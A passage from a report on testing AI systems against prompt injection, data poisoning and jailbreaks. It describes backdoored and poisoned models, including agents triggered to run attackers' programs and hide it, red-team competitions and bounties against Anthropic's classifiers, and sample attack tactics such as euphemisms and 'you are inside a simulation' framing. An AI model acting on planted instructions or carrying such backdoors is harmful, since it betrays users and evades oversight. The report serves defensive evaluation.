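Testers can check such a design without relying on their skill at writing injections. They can replace the quarantined model with a program that returns whatever they choose, which is the worst any injection could achieve, and see whether a forbidden tool call gets through. They can also review the rules and the interpreter's code. A mistake in either would still be a weakness, but engineers can find and fix it as an ordinary software fault.

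The guarantee has gaps in practice. CaMeL's plans use a restricted form of Python, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) warns that some features of the language make plans hard to analyse in advance and prevent strong guarantees about where data flows. A malicious e-mail can also still corrupt the content of an answer, for instance by making the quarantined model leave an urgent message out of the summary. Debenedetti and colleagues had raised the same problem for isolation in general, with the example of a hotel listing that makes the model recommend that hotel. No rule on tool calls prevents this kind of corruption, so testers still have to measure how often it happens.

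How much CaMeL reduces an agent's usefulness depends on the work. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all injections in AgentDojo while completing a comparable share of tasks. It would probably lose more usefulness in an environment like AgentDyn, because the privileged model never reads the outside text and so can't easily change its plan in response to a doctor's letter. Someone also has to write the rules for every tool. And a receptionist who has to confirm thirty messages a day may soon approve them all without looking.

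Like CaMeL, Microsoft's FIDES tracks the flow of information and uses fixed rules to block indirect injections, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports. Both suit an agent with a few predictable jobs better than a general assistant that must handle whatever its user asks.

### Who can test what

No single company can test the clinic's assistant completely. The firm that trained the language model can attack it in typical environments with trained attackers and hundreds of attempts, but it has never seen the software company's product. The software company can test the product with its own tools and filters, but not the hospital's configuration. The hospital probably has nobody who can write an adaptive attack.

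TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* recommends that testing cover connectors, retrieval systems, uploads and browsing tools as well as the model. The deployer chooses or can change most of these. America First Policy Institute's *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security* similarly proposes separate security standards for developers of frontier models and for institutions that use agents. In January 2026, CAISI (2026) was still asking the public how to measure whether organisations develop and deploy agents securely, so detailed federal test methods may take a while.

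The hospital's share of the testing can be small. Its staff could list every route by which outsiders' text reaches the assistant, and every tool that can send, change or delete something. They could then set up a copy of the mailbox with invented patients and plant a harmless instruction in each route, such as an order to email a code word to a test address, to see which ones the assistant follows. The exercise would reveal a connection that bypasses the filter, or an account with far more access than it needs. A clean result wouldn't show that the assistant resists skilled attackers. For that, the hospital would need the software company's test figures, including the number of attempts and which safeguards were on.

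The hospital would also have to repeat the test, because a new model version, an edited prompt or a changed document collection can alter a product's behaviour without any visible change to the surrounding software (Zhou, 2026, *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*). The hospital can't retest after an update it hasn't heard about, so its contract should require the software company to announce changes to the model, and the software company needs the same promise from the model's developer.

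Some of the most useful fixes don't depend on the model. If the hospital's mail server lets the assistant send laboratory reports only to the address on the patient's record, the planted e-mail can't get them sent to a stranger. A tester can confirm this in an afternoon.

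## Experiments on poisoning

A prompt injection arrives while the assistant is working, so testers can send one and watch what happens. Poison usually enters much earlier, and its effects may stay hidden. Testers can plant poison themselves in a copy of the system, or they can do the much harder job of searching a finished model for a backdoor that somebody else may have planted.

### Planting poison on purpose

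In a poisoning simulation, the testers know what to look for because they wrote the poison. For the clinic's assistant, the software company could do this:

1. Copy the e-mail archive and plant the phrase that triggers early appointments in a known number of messages.
2. Run the copy through the usual data checks and count how many edited messages they catch.
3. Train one model on what is left and another on the untouched archive.
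4. Send both models messages with the phrase, without it, and with similar phrases.

The model trained on the untouched archive is the control. If it also gives early appointments to people who use the phrase, the poison isn't the cause. Testing similar phrases shows how precise the backdoor is, and so how likely an ordinary patient is to trigger it by accident.

The most useful result is the number of edited messages an attacker needs. The company can repeat the exercise with 10, 30, 100 and 300 edits, then ask whether one employee could make that many changes unnoticed. The number may well be small. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) used a training set of 24,500 examples, of which 4,500 taught the model to refuse harmful requests. With 90 of those 4,500 examples (2 per cent) poisoned, attacks with the trigger succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time, while the success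 rate without the trigger stayed near zero.

### 250 documents

Earlier research on pretraining (the first and longest stage of training, mostly on web text) assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1 per cent. That would make large models hard to poison, because they train on so much text. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and planted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in each model's training data.

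Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger and then several hundred random tokens. The aim was a model that wrote gibberish after the trigger and behaved normally otherwise. With 100 documents the attack didn't work. With 250 it worked on every size of model, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so for the largest model the poison came to:

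250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens

420,000 / 260 billion ≈ 0.00016%

At 0.1 per cent, the attacker would have needed about 155,000 documents. A likely explanation is that larger models are trained on more clean text but also learn more from each example, and the two effects roughly cancel out.

The pattern also holds at later stages of training. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) reports the same for reinforcement learning, and *SilentCall* (2026) reports it for backdoors that make an agent call tools without the user noticing.

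But the figure of 250 applies to one harmless behaviour, which the researchers chose because they could measure it without further training. They didn't test whether the backdoor would survive the safety training commercial models go through. In a separate experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, more training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

### Harmful behaviour and later training

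Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a much more dangerous backdoor. They poisoned the pretraining data of three models, then trained each into an agent that types commands on a computer, using only clean data for the later stages. The trigger was meant to make the agent download and run a program from the attacker's server. It was either a string of rare characters or an ordinary folder name containing the name of a company. These are the results after all the later training:

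| Model size (parameters) | Success with folder name | Success with rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

An attack counted as successful if at least one of 32 attempts at a prompt produced the command. The folder name is the more worrying trigger because the victim's own computer can supply it.

Poison made up 0.1 per cent of the training text in this attack, or roughly 500,000 short documents, far more than in the gibberish attack. In a single training run with 2,500 poisoned documents, the rare string worked on only 1.4 per cent of prompts. Hu and colleagues didn't try such small amounts with the folder name, so nobody knows how few documents that version needs.

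Documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose, as a software manual might, produced the 92.7 per cent result, compared with 3.2 per cent for imitation conversations in which an assistant obeyed the trigger. A filter that looks for fake conversations would therefore miss the stronger attack. Standard ability tests wouldn't reveal the poisoning either, because the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5 per cent on them and the clean one 58.3.

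Success rose with model size in these experiments, but *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite trend. It used poison without a trigger to make models favour one company over a rival. Fine-tuning on clean data left about 40 per cent of the effect in a model with 65 million parameters, but less than 15 per cent in one with 709 million. The behaviours and model sizes differ between the studies, so both results can be right, but a developer can't yet assume that a large model will respond to poison as a small one did.

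### Getting the poison in

All these experimenters put the poison directly into the training data, which an outsider usually can't do. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, studied how an outsider might do it. Some large image collections are lists of web addresses, and the researchers priced the expired domains on those lists. For $60 a year, anyone could have bought enough of them to control 0.01 per cent of the images in either of two popular collections, LAION-400M (about 40,000 images) or COYO-700M.

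To test whether this would be enough, the researchers replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen picture 60 per cent of the time. They also bought a few domains, logged the requests without serving any images, and counted more than 800 downloads they could have poisoned. They found no signs that anyone had carried out such an attack on the two collections they checked.

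Graf and colleagues studied an attacker who posts comments on other people's web pages. They planted comments in saved copies of pages, which harmed nobody, and ran the pages through the filters that developers of an open model had used. About 3.4 per cent of pages had comment sections, text extraction kept 71.9 per cent of the planted comments, and 5.5 per cent of the pages with those comments passed the filters:

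0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%

To get 250 poisoned documents into the final data, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automated posting. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training. Rewriting removed gibberish poison but kept about two-thirds of the false claims, so against such a developer the 250-document attack might fail while a plainly written false claim might get through. Poisoned advertisements did not work because their text never reached the extracted pages.

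This is also a poisoning simulation, although it covers only the data pipeline. It costs very little compared with training a large model, and it measures something the developer can fix.

### Poisoning a retrieval store

An attacker can poison the documents that a system looks up instead of its training data. The draft standard prEN 18282 from CEN-CENELEC counts this as data poisoning too. Suppose the clinic's assistant answers questions from a shared folder of leaflets. Anyone who can add a file could plant one saying that patients may eat before an operation. The file needs only a false statement, not instructions to the model as in a prompt injection.

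Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, built poisoned texts in two parts. One part resembles the question, so that the search finds the text, and the other leads the model to the attacker's false answer. They planted five of these for each target question in a store of about 2.7 million texts. The system gave the attacker's answer to 97 per cent of the target questions, although the attacker could neither read the store nor query the model.

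Researchers have since proposed defences, but how well these appear to work depends heavily on the scoring. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) scored the same saved answers in two ways. One set had 100 questions, each with one planted text. When a program counted the answers that contained the attacker's claim, a defence called TrustRAG appeared to have no effect, with 60 such answers both with and without it. When a language model judged whether each answer endorsed the claim, the count fell from 35 without TrustRAG to 11 with it. Many of the defended answers had mentioned the claim only to question or reject it. By this second measure, telling the model to be wary of unreliable evidence raised the count from 35 to 61.

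Detection also depends on the number of planted texts. One detector caught 59 of 60 successful attacks with one planted text per question, and none with five. The system read only five texts per question, so five planted ones could displace all the genuine ones. A provider that tested with one text could truthfully report a 98 per cent detection rate for a filter that an attacker could defeat by planting five.

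This test doesn't require training a model. The hospital could add a few false leaflets to a copy of the folder, ask the assistant about them, and repeat the test whenever the folder or the search tool changed.

### Searching a finished model

The software company didn't train the language model it uses, so it can't simulate poisoning of the model's original training data and can only examine the finished model. This is difficult because the tester doesn't know the trigger. If the trigger were three words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there would be 10^12 possibilities, and a tester who tried 1,000 a second would need about 32 years to try them all.

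According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a Microsoft scanner that needs no knowledge of the trigger flagged 36 of 41 models poisoned to produce fixed outputs and none of 13 clean ones. That is a good result, but with only 13 clean models, the true rate of false alarms could be as high as 21 per cent, by the same arithmetic as the rule of three. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters. A method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) found phrases such as "you are now deployed" in a model whose real trigger was a marker containing the word "DEPLOYMENT". None of the phrases set off the backdoor, but they would give an investigator a starting point for finding the trigger.

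Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that a dishonest trainer can plant backdoors that no efficient test will find, assuming that some standard problems in cryptography are hard. One construction uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. For example, the trainer could add a hidden check to a loan-approval model so that it changes its answer when the last digits of an application form a valid signature. A tester who can only query the model would have to forge a signature to find even one application that the backdoor affects.

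This works for any model, but only against testers who can't see inside it. For testers who can read all the parameters, the proof covers only a few simple training methods, where the trainer hides the backdoor in the random numbers that start the training. It doesn't cover today's large language models. It also assumes the attacker runs the training. Goldwasser and colleagues think backdoors planted through poisoned data would probably be detectable.

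Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, supports part of that view with a proof. If an attacker plants the rule that decides what counts as a trigger only through the labels on poisoned examples, the training process has to learn the rule from those examples. A defender with the model's parameters and equally many labelled examples can run the same process and learn the rule too. The attacker therefore can't use this method to plant a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. In experiments on four language models, both sides learned a simple secret rule with 85 to 94 per cent accuracy, while both scored at chance on a rule based on a hard cryptographic problem.

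The defender still needs examples of the trigger, which someone inspecting an unfamiliar model doesn't have. Kaneko tried to find them with an existing search tool, which worked well when the trigger consisted of one or two strings but mostly failed when it required ten. The proof is most useful after an incident, when investigators have logs of the inputs that caused it.

### Auditing the pipeline instead

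An auditor doesn't need to know the trigger to check where data came from and who could change it. At the software company, this would mean finding out who had access to the e-mail archive, reading the log of changes, and confirming that the file used for training matches the one the clinic exported. A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, makes the last check easy. Carlini and colleagues recommended hashes to the maintainers of the ten image collections they studied, and six adopted them. ETSI's standard requires documentation of data sources, which would give an auditor a starting point.

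These controls have gaps. A matching hash shows that a file hasn't changed since someone recorded the hash, but not that the file was clean then. On the day COYO-700M came out, 0.1 per cent of its images were already on expired domains that an attacker could have bought for less than $1,000. Hash checks also reject files with harmless changes, such as images that a website has resized. Checking the source can miss a malicious comment on a respectable news site.

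Filters can catch some poisoned documents, but a percentage catch rate is hard to judge given the finding that an attack's success depends on the absolute number that get through. If an attacker needs 250 documents to get through and submits 10,000 to the filter, the filter has to remove more than 97.5 per cent of them. If the attacker submits a million, it has to remove more than 99.975 per cent. A provider that reports a catch rate should also say how many poisoned documents it assumes an attacker could submit. It can measure the rate by feeding marked, harmless documents into the start of the pipeline and counting how many remain at the end.

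None of this protects a customer from a dishonest supplier. In principle, the supplier could prove mathematically that it ran an agreed training method on agreed data with properly random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that producing this proof takes considerably more work than the training itself, and that the proof isn't enough when the customer relies on the supplier's expertise to choose the method. For agents, Hu and colleagues recommend limiting and checking the commands an agent can run. As with prompt injection, these limits work even if no one has found the trigger.

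### What developers can afford to retrain

The clinic's image classifier is small. If training it takes an hour, the software company can train 50 poisoned copies in about two days, varying the amount of poison and repeating each amount several times. Fine-tuning the assistant on the e-mail archive costs more, but an ordinary company can still afford it. Many systems in the EU's high-risk tier are probably of these two kinds, so the poisoning resistance tests in prEN 18282 could reasonably include real retraining.

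For a frontier model, the calculation is very different. The largest model that Souly and colleagues trained took about:

6 × (1.3 × 10^10) × (2.6 × 10^11) ≈ 2 × 10^22 operations

A model at the EU's threshold for systemic risk takes 500 times as much compute to train. Testing three amounts of poison three times each would require nine full training runs, which developers will not pay for and a regulator could not sensibly demand.

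Such a developer can still poison much smaller models, or simulate attacks on the fine-tuning stages, where the data sets are smaller. It can also resume training from a checkpoint saved halfway through and add poison there, as Souly and colleagues did with an open model of 6.9 billion parameters because full runs were too expensive. The results would be estimates for the full model, and they could be too high or too low because findings on the effect of model size conflict. Tests of the data pipeline don't have this problem, because the developer can run them on the same crawlers and filters that supply the real model.

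## Red-team exercises with human attackers

Someone has to decide what counts as harm before an automated test can look for it. A program can try ten thousand ways to make a clinic's AI assistant forward laboratory reports, but it won't check whether the assistant tells a jealous husband when his wife's next appointment is unless a person has thought of that case.

Microsoft's AI red team had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products by October 2024. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend starting from a possible harm and working back to the attacks that could cause it. In one operation, the team tested whether a language model could run a phone scam. They jailbroke the model by telling it that nobody would be hurt, gave it notes on persuasion, and connected it to speech-to-text and text-to-speech software. This produced an automated scammer that could hold a spoken conversation.

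People also find new ways to achieve a known attack goal. One model that accepted images usually refused illegal requests typed as text but often complied when testers wrote the instructions across an image.

Some results need human judgement. To look for gender bias in an image generator, the team requested scenes such as a secretary talking to a boss, generated 50 images from each prompt, and labelled them by hand. A single picture of a male boss and a female secretary doesn't prove bias, so someone has to decide when a pattern across the images becomes a harm.

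Microsoft's testers use an automated tool, PyRIT, to send attacks in bulk and estimate how often a failure recurs. For the company's Phi-3 language models, they alternated several rounds of attack and repair. This works well for a company that wants to improve a product, but the published account is weak evidence of how secure the products are, because Microsoft chose which cases to describe and reported no overall attack success rate.

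### What the organiser decides

Who is recruited and how long they work determine which flaws a red-team exercise can find. A novice working for an hour will find problems that ordinary users might meet. A thousand separate one-hour sessions won't produce an attack that takes 30 hours to develop.

How a red-team exercise pays its attackers affects what they work on. In the prompt-injection competition that Nasr and colleagues held, longer attacks scored fewer points, and the shortest successful attack on each problem won $200. Those rules arguably reward shortening a working attack more than looking for a second one.

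The organiser also decides how much the attackers know about the system, what feedback they get and what counts as success. If the company whose product failed controls publication, outsiders may never hear about the worst findings.

### Thousands of people at DEF CON

The public exercise at the 2023 DEF CON hacker conference in Las Vegas was meant to be broad. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* reports that 2,244 people tested eight language models over two and a half days. According to Business Wire's *More Than 2200 Participants Exchange More Than 165000 Messages*, participants included 220 community college students and held 17,469 conversations on 21 challenges. Each person averaged about eight conversations of about nine messages each.

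Participants earned points for each challenge, for example 20 for a false claim about a historical political figure and 50 for bias against a group of people, according to KQED. Austin Carson, one of the organisers, told KQED that people from different backgrounds use language and reason differently, so a broad crowd should try things that a company's own staff would not.

The models were fairly hard to trick into breaking their rules but easy to lead into mistakes. ITPro Today reports that judges accepted 76 per cent of submissions on faulty mathematics, 61 per cent on false geography and 45 per cent on false legal information. Participants made only 2,702 submissions, about one for every six conversations, and presumably sent in the ones they thought had worked, so these figures are not the models' error rates.

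Eight short conversations per person also show little about how well the models would withstand a skilled attacker who kept trying for weeks. The organisers gave the report to their partners, including companies, before publication. Some of its authors worked for Cohere and Google, though they described their analysis as independent.

In a later DEF CON exercise, participants looked for flaws missing from the model card, a document describing what the model is meant to do. Such flaws were harder to find than one-off jailbreaks (CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*).

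### Two million attacks on agents

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public competition that Gray Swan ran in March and April 2025, with 44 scenarios, 22 models and $171,800 in prizes. In one scenario, attackers tried to make a shopping assistant buy a gun when it had information that its user was 14. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 succeeded. Every model failed repeatedly on every kind of behaviour the attackers targeted.

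The success rate was about 3.4 per cent per attempt but 12.7 per cent per user session. Indirect injections succeeded in 27.1 per cent of sessions, compared with 5.7 per cent for attacks typed straight into the chat.

The organisers turned 4,700 of the best attacks into a fixed test, which is a good use of a human exercise because developers can rerun the attacks cheaply. One attack per behaviour succeeded on 20 to 60 per cent of the behaviours, depending on the model, and ten attacks per behaviour succeeded on nearly all of them on most models. The organisers planned to keep the leaderboard private so that developers couldn't train against it.

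Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections*, report on a follow-up with 464 participants, 13 models and $40,000 in prizes. Attackers generally had to make the agent do something harmful and also keep any sign of it out of the agent's final reply. Participants could try an attack privately before asking for a verdict, which again gives two rates:

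8,648 / 271,588 attempts ≈ 3.2%

8,648 / 67,634 submissions ≈ 12.8%

Attackers succeeded in 0.5 per cent of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5, the lowest rate, and 8.5 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the highest. But they beat Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted, so a company whose agent does one of those 13 jobs would learn little from the 0.5 per cent figure.

Participants saw the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, which real attackers usually don't. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper limit for single-turn attacks. That limit seems too low, because more skilled participants could have succeeded more often. Successes also accumulated at a roughly steady pace, so a longer competition would probably have found more.

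Attacks that beat strong models transferred best to other models. The researchers reran 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5, and their success rate ranged from 44 to 81 per cent across the other models. None of the attacks taken from Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, worked on Opus 4.5. A developer who tests a strong model with attacks written for weak ones could easily record no successful attacks even if the model is vulnerable to others.

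The number of participants is a poor guide to the strength of an exercise. Dziemian and colleagues found five attack templates that worked across several scenarios and models with only small changes, and for four of them a single person wrote all the attacks. The most successful template, which told the agent that it was inside a simulation, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

Each developer receives the attacks on its own models, and the British and American government institutes receive all the attacks. The public gets the testing software and 95 attacks on Qwen that did not work on any closed model. This keeps dangerous attacks out of circulation, but it also prevents outsiders from checking most of the results, and several of the paper's authors work for companies whose models were in the competition.

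The competition is now held repeatedly, with five rounds between January and August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Gray Swan has added a three-week public bounty for attacks on the versions of agents that customers use, which should be a more realistic test than attacks on agents with simulated tools.

### Months of attacks on one safeguard

Anthropic tested its Constitutional Classifiers, the filters that AISI later attacked automatically, in depth. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the first round. Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 actively took part over two months. They had to find a single jailbreak that made the model answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic explained how the system was built, offered up to $15,000 per report and paid out $95,000.

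An answer passed if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. None of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions, though nine passed on more than six. The programmer Simon Willison objected that a partial jailbreak would also reveal a worrying gap. Someone who already knows most of a process may need only three of the ten answers.

Three details weaken the result further:

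- The prototype refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic. A filter that strict is far easier to defend than one that customers would tolerate. The better-known figure, a 0.38-point rise in refusals, belongs to a later version that these people never attacked.
- One report did seem to contain a universal jailbreak, but a software fault had let up to 128 tokens through after the filter had flagged the answer. Sharma and colleagues didn't count it because the classifier had worked. A real attacker would have had the answer anyway.
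- Many of the best reports exploited the scoring, for example by drawing out very long answers that picked up points through sheer volume.

In February 2025 Anthropic ran a week-long public demonstration of its classifiers, with eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. One of the four, a team, had a universal jailbreak, and another had one that Anthropic considered borderline. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000. It noted that an automatic grader had given participants faster feedback than a criminal would get, and that the company had left the classifiers unchanged all week.

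Later bounties paid up to $25,000 (Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*) and then $35,000. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four versions of the system and counts an attack as a high-risk flaw if it succeeds on more than five of eight questions.

| Version | Attempts | High-risk flaws | Flaws that passed on all eight questions | Live traffic refused |
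|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% |
| One filter that reads both sides | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage filter | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% |

Attackers beat the first version by splitting a request across pieces of code, or by having the model call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings". A filter that checked only the answer did not detect the harm. Two attacks of this general kind also cut the model's accuracy on hard science questions from 74 per cent to 32 per cent in one case and 49 per cent in the other.

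The final version has the lowest rate of high-risk flaws, but that rate is based on a single flaw, which is very little evidence. If the final version were as weak as the two-stage filter, 198,000 attempts would be expected to reveal about 1.7 flaws, and testers would find one or none about 48 per cent of the time. Even if it were as weak as the first version, they would find one or none about 12 per cent of the time. The comparison is weaker still because one person's attempts aren't independent and because Anthropic changed the prizes and half of the questions during testing. The drop in refusals from the prototype's 44 per cent is much better established, because it was measured on live traffic.

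### What "no universal jailbreak" rules out

A company that announces "no universal jailbreak in 3,000 hours" invites readers to treat each hour as a separate test. Because people learn as they go, it makes more sense to count people. If the 183 participants in the first round worked separately, the rule of three gives:

3 / 183 ≈ 1.6%

So as many as one in 60 similar people might have succeeded with similar time, pay and feedback. In the public round, one entrant in 339 did, or about 0.3 per cent. If that had also been the true rate in the first round, the chance of a clean result would have been:

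(1 − 1/339)^183 ≈ 58%

The two rounds used different questions and probably different versions of the filter, so this is only an illustration. But it shows that the later jailbreak was not very surprising, because the first result was compatible with a system that a somewhat larger crowd would break within a week.

Time per person also matters. Sharma and colleagues' best estimate of the total was 4,720 hours, or about 26 hours per active participant. Bounty hunters later found four jailbreaks that passed on all eight questions in the first version in the table and reported taking 27 hours on average, so many people in the first round may have stopped too early.

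The bound also applies only to the kind of attacker who took part. No bounty hunter found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage filter, but Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the bounty did, with substantial effort and automated tools. A developer who reports a clean exercise should therefore give the number of active participants, their typical hours, the top prize, the feedback they received and the share of ordinary requests the system refused, rather than only the total hours.

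### Would another team find the same flaws?

Two groups reached different results on the same two-stage filter. A red team's list of flaws shows that those flaws exist, but a shorter list from another team doesn't show that the system it tested is safer.

Success rates from human exercises are no more stable. In the competition by Nasr and colleagues, attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 9.3 per cent of the time with no defence and 23.8 per cent with the PromptGuard filter. It is more likely that different people attempted the two problems, or that they reused attacks they had already perfected, than that the filter weakened the model. Even the same attack may not work twice, as Dziemian and colleagues found when they reran successful attacks on the same models.

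If a company can afford two teams, it can learn something from the overlap. Suppose one team finds 20 flaws in the clinic's assistant, another finds 15, and five are on both lists. The second team rediscovered a third of its own list's worth from the first, so the first team probably found about a third of all the flaws:

20 × 15 / 5 = 60 flaws in total

The two teams have found 30 different flaws between them, and the number found by both teams suggests that about 30 more remain. Biologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. The true number is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the easy flaws, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low.

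People also disagree about what counts as a flaw. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) had reviewers judge whether attacks had succeeded, and measured their agreement with a statistic that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The highest value was 0.55. If two reviewers would agree half the time by chance, they agreed on about 78 per cent of cases. A company can improve agreement by writing precise criteria, which is easier to do for a leaked report than for an offensive joke.

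Testers' backgrounds account for some of the disagreement. *STAR* (2024) cites research showing that race, gender and region influence what people judge objectionable, and notes that earlier red teams were mostly white and worked mainly in English. None of the 22 practitioners interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) had worked on red teaming with experts from outside computer science. Singapore deliberately recruits testers from varied backgrounds, and its 2026 exercise brought together more than 80 people from 14 Asian countries to look for data leaks in AI applications (IMDA, *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge*, 2026).

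Testing for a harm can distress the people whom that harm affects. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), people subject to a Korean stereotype about provincial universities tried to make models repeat it. They struggled at first but quickly developed sophisticated attacks after their first success. Their distress rose and their regard for their own group fell, though their personal self-esteem held steady. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise red teams to let testers step away from disturbing material and to provide mental health support. An organiser who recruits affected people should budget for these measures along with the prizes.

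## Penetration testing where it is already compulsory

Penetration testers attack the systems around a model, whereas the contestants in these exercises attacked the model itself by sending it messages. Financial regulators already require penetration testing from the largest firms, and the US Food and Drug Administration expects to see the results before a medical device goes on sale.

### What the test covers and what it misses

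For the clinic's assistant and image classifier, a penetration test could cover five areas:

| Area | What the tester tries | What an attacker could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Interfaces | Open another patient's conversation without permission | Patients' records |
| Credentials | Find the assistant's mailbox password in code, logs or shared folders | Everything the assistant can read |
| Tool permissions | Take over the assistant's account and list what it can send, change or delete | Powers the assistant never needed |
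| Connected services | Exploit outdated software in the booking system or document store | A route into the hospital's network |
| Stored model weights (parameters) | Copy or replace the classifier's file | A copy to practise evasion on, or a chance to install a backdoored model |

Even if the testers find nothing in any of the five, an e-mail with hidden instructions could make the assistant forward ten laboratory reports, because that attack uses the assistant's own access and needs no break-in. The test also wouldn't show whether faint marks on a scan fool the classifier, or whether the e-mail archive contains a backdoor.

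Penetration testing and adversarial robustness testing overlap on tool permissions. A penetration tester can discover, without writing a prompt injection, that the assistant can send laboratory reports to any address, which is the permission that would make an injection harmful. Whether the tester may also try injections depends on the contract.

Penetration tests can also miss ordinary break-ins. According to *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190*, conventional tests often examine a single system in isolation and don't assess a targeted attack on a whole organisation, including its staff and procedures. The EU therefore requires its most important financial firms to undergo a second, much larger kind of test.

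### Two levels of testing in European finance

The European Union's *Regulation 2022/2554* (2022), known as the Digital Operational Resilience Act or DORA, has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since 17 January 2025. The European Union put the testing duties in Articles 24 to 27:

| Firm | Duty | Minimum frequency | Testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microenterprise | Tests chosen according to risk | None fixed | No rule on independence |
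| Any other financial firm | Appropriate tests of all systems that support critical or important functions | Yearly | Independent, internal or external |
| Securities depository or clearing house | The same, plus a vulnerability assessment | Before each deployment | The same |
| Designated firm | The yearly tests, plus a threat-led penetration test on live systems | Every three years | For threat-led tests, external at least every third time |
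| Designated bank that counts as "significant" | The same | Every three years | For threat-led tests, always external |

Article 25 of DORA lists penetration testing as one example of an appropriate test, along with vulnerability scans, source code reviews and questionnaires. An ordinary firm must test every year, but the test doesn't have to be a penetration test. Some small firms follow simplified rules, which still require a security testing plan (Advisera, *Commission Delegated Regulation that supports DORA regulation*).

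The yearly duty covers an AI system if it supports a critical function, as a bank's fraud detector might. Firms are supposed to take new risks into account, but Article 25 doesn't mention evasion, poisoning or prompt injection. A bank could scan the fraud detector's servers every year without checking whether a small change to a fraudulent payment gets it past the model.

Financial authorities decide which firms must undergo threat-led tests. They start with a list that includes:

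- banks that regulators have identified as systemically important;
- payment firms that handled more than €150 billion in each of the previous two years;
- all securities depositories and clearing houses;
- trading venues with the largest national market share or more than 5 per cent of the EU market;
- the largest insurers.

An authority can excuse a firm on the list whose importance and risks don't justify the test, and can add other firms. It can also change the three-year interval for a particular firm. The European Central Bank (ECB) is the authority for significant banks, according to its *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025).

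### How a threat-led test works

To begin the test, an outside intelligence provider typically spends about four weeks studying who might attack the firm and how. The firm then chooses at least three scenarios. One may be a fictional future threat, so a bank could include an attack that begins with a prompt injection against its customer assistant.

The testers then attack the live systems for at least 12 weeks. Only a small control team inside the firm knows about the test, because security staff who expected an attack would be more alert than usual. If the testers get stuck, the control team can give them information or access to let them test the later stages of the attack. Afterwards, the testers and defenders replay the attack together.

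The European Commission also sets minimum qualifications. An external team needs a manager with five years' experience, at least two more testers with two years each, and five references. A firm needs the authority's approval to use its own staff, and a mixed team counts as internal. A firm other than a significant bank could therefore go nine years between fully external tests if it tests every three years.

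The whole process takes more than a year if the firm uses all the time it has. It gets six months to define the scope, ten weeks after the attack for reports and the replay, and another eight weeks for a repair plan:

26 + 4 + 12 + 10 + 8 = 60 weeks

That excludes the authority's approval time. The live attack can also cause outages or damage data, which is another reason to limit these tests to firms whose failure would hurt many others.

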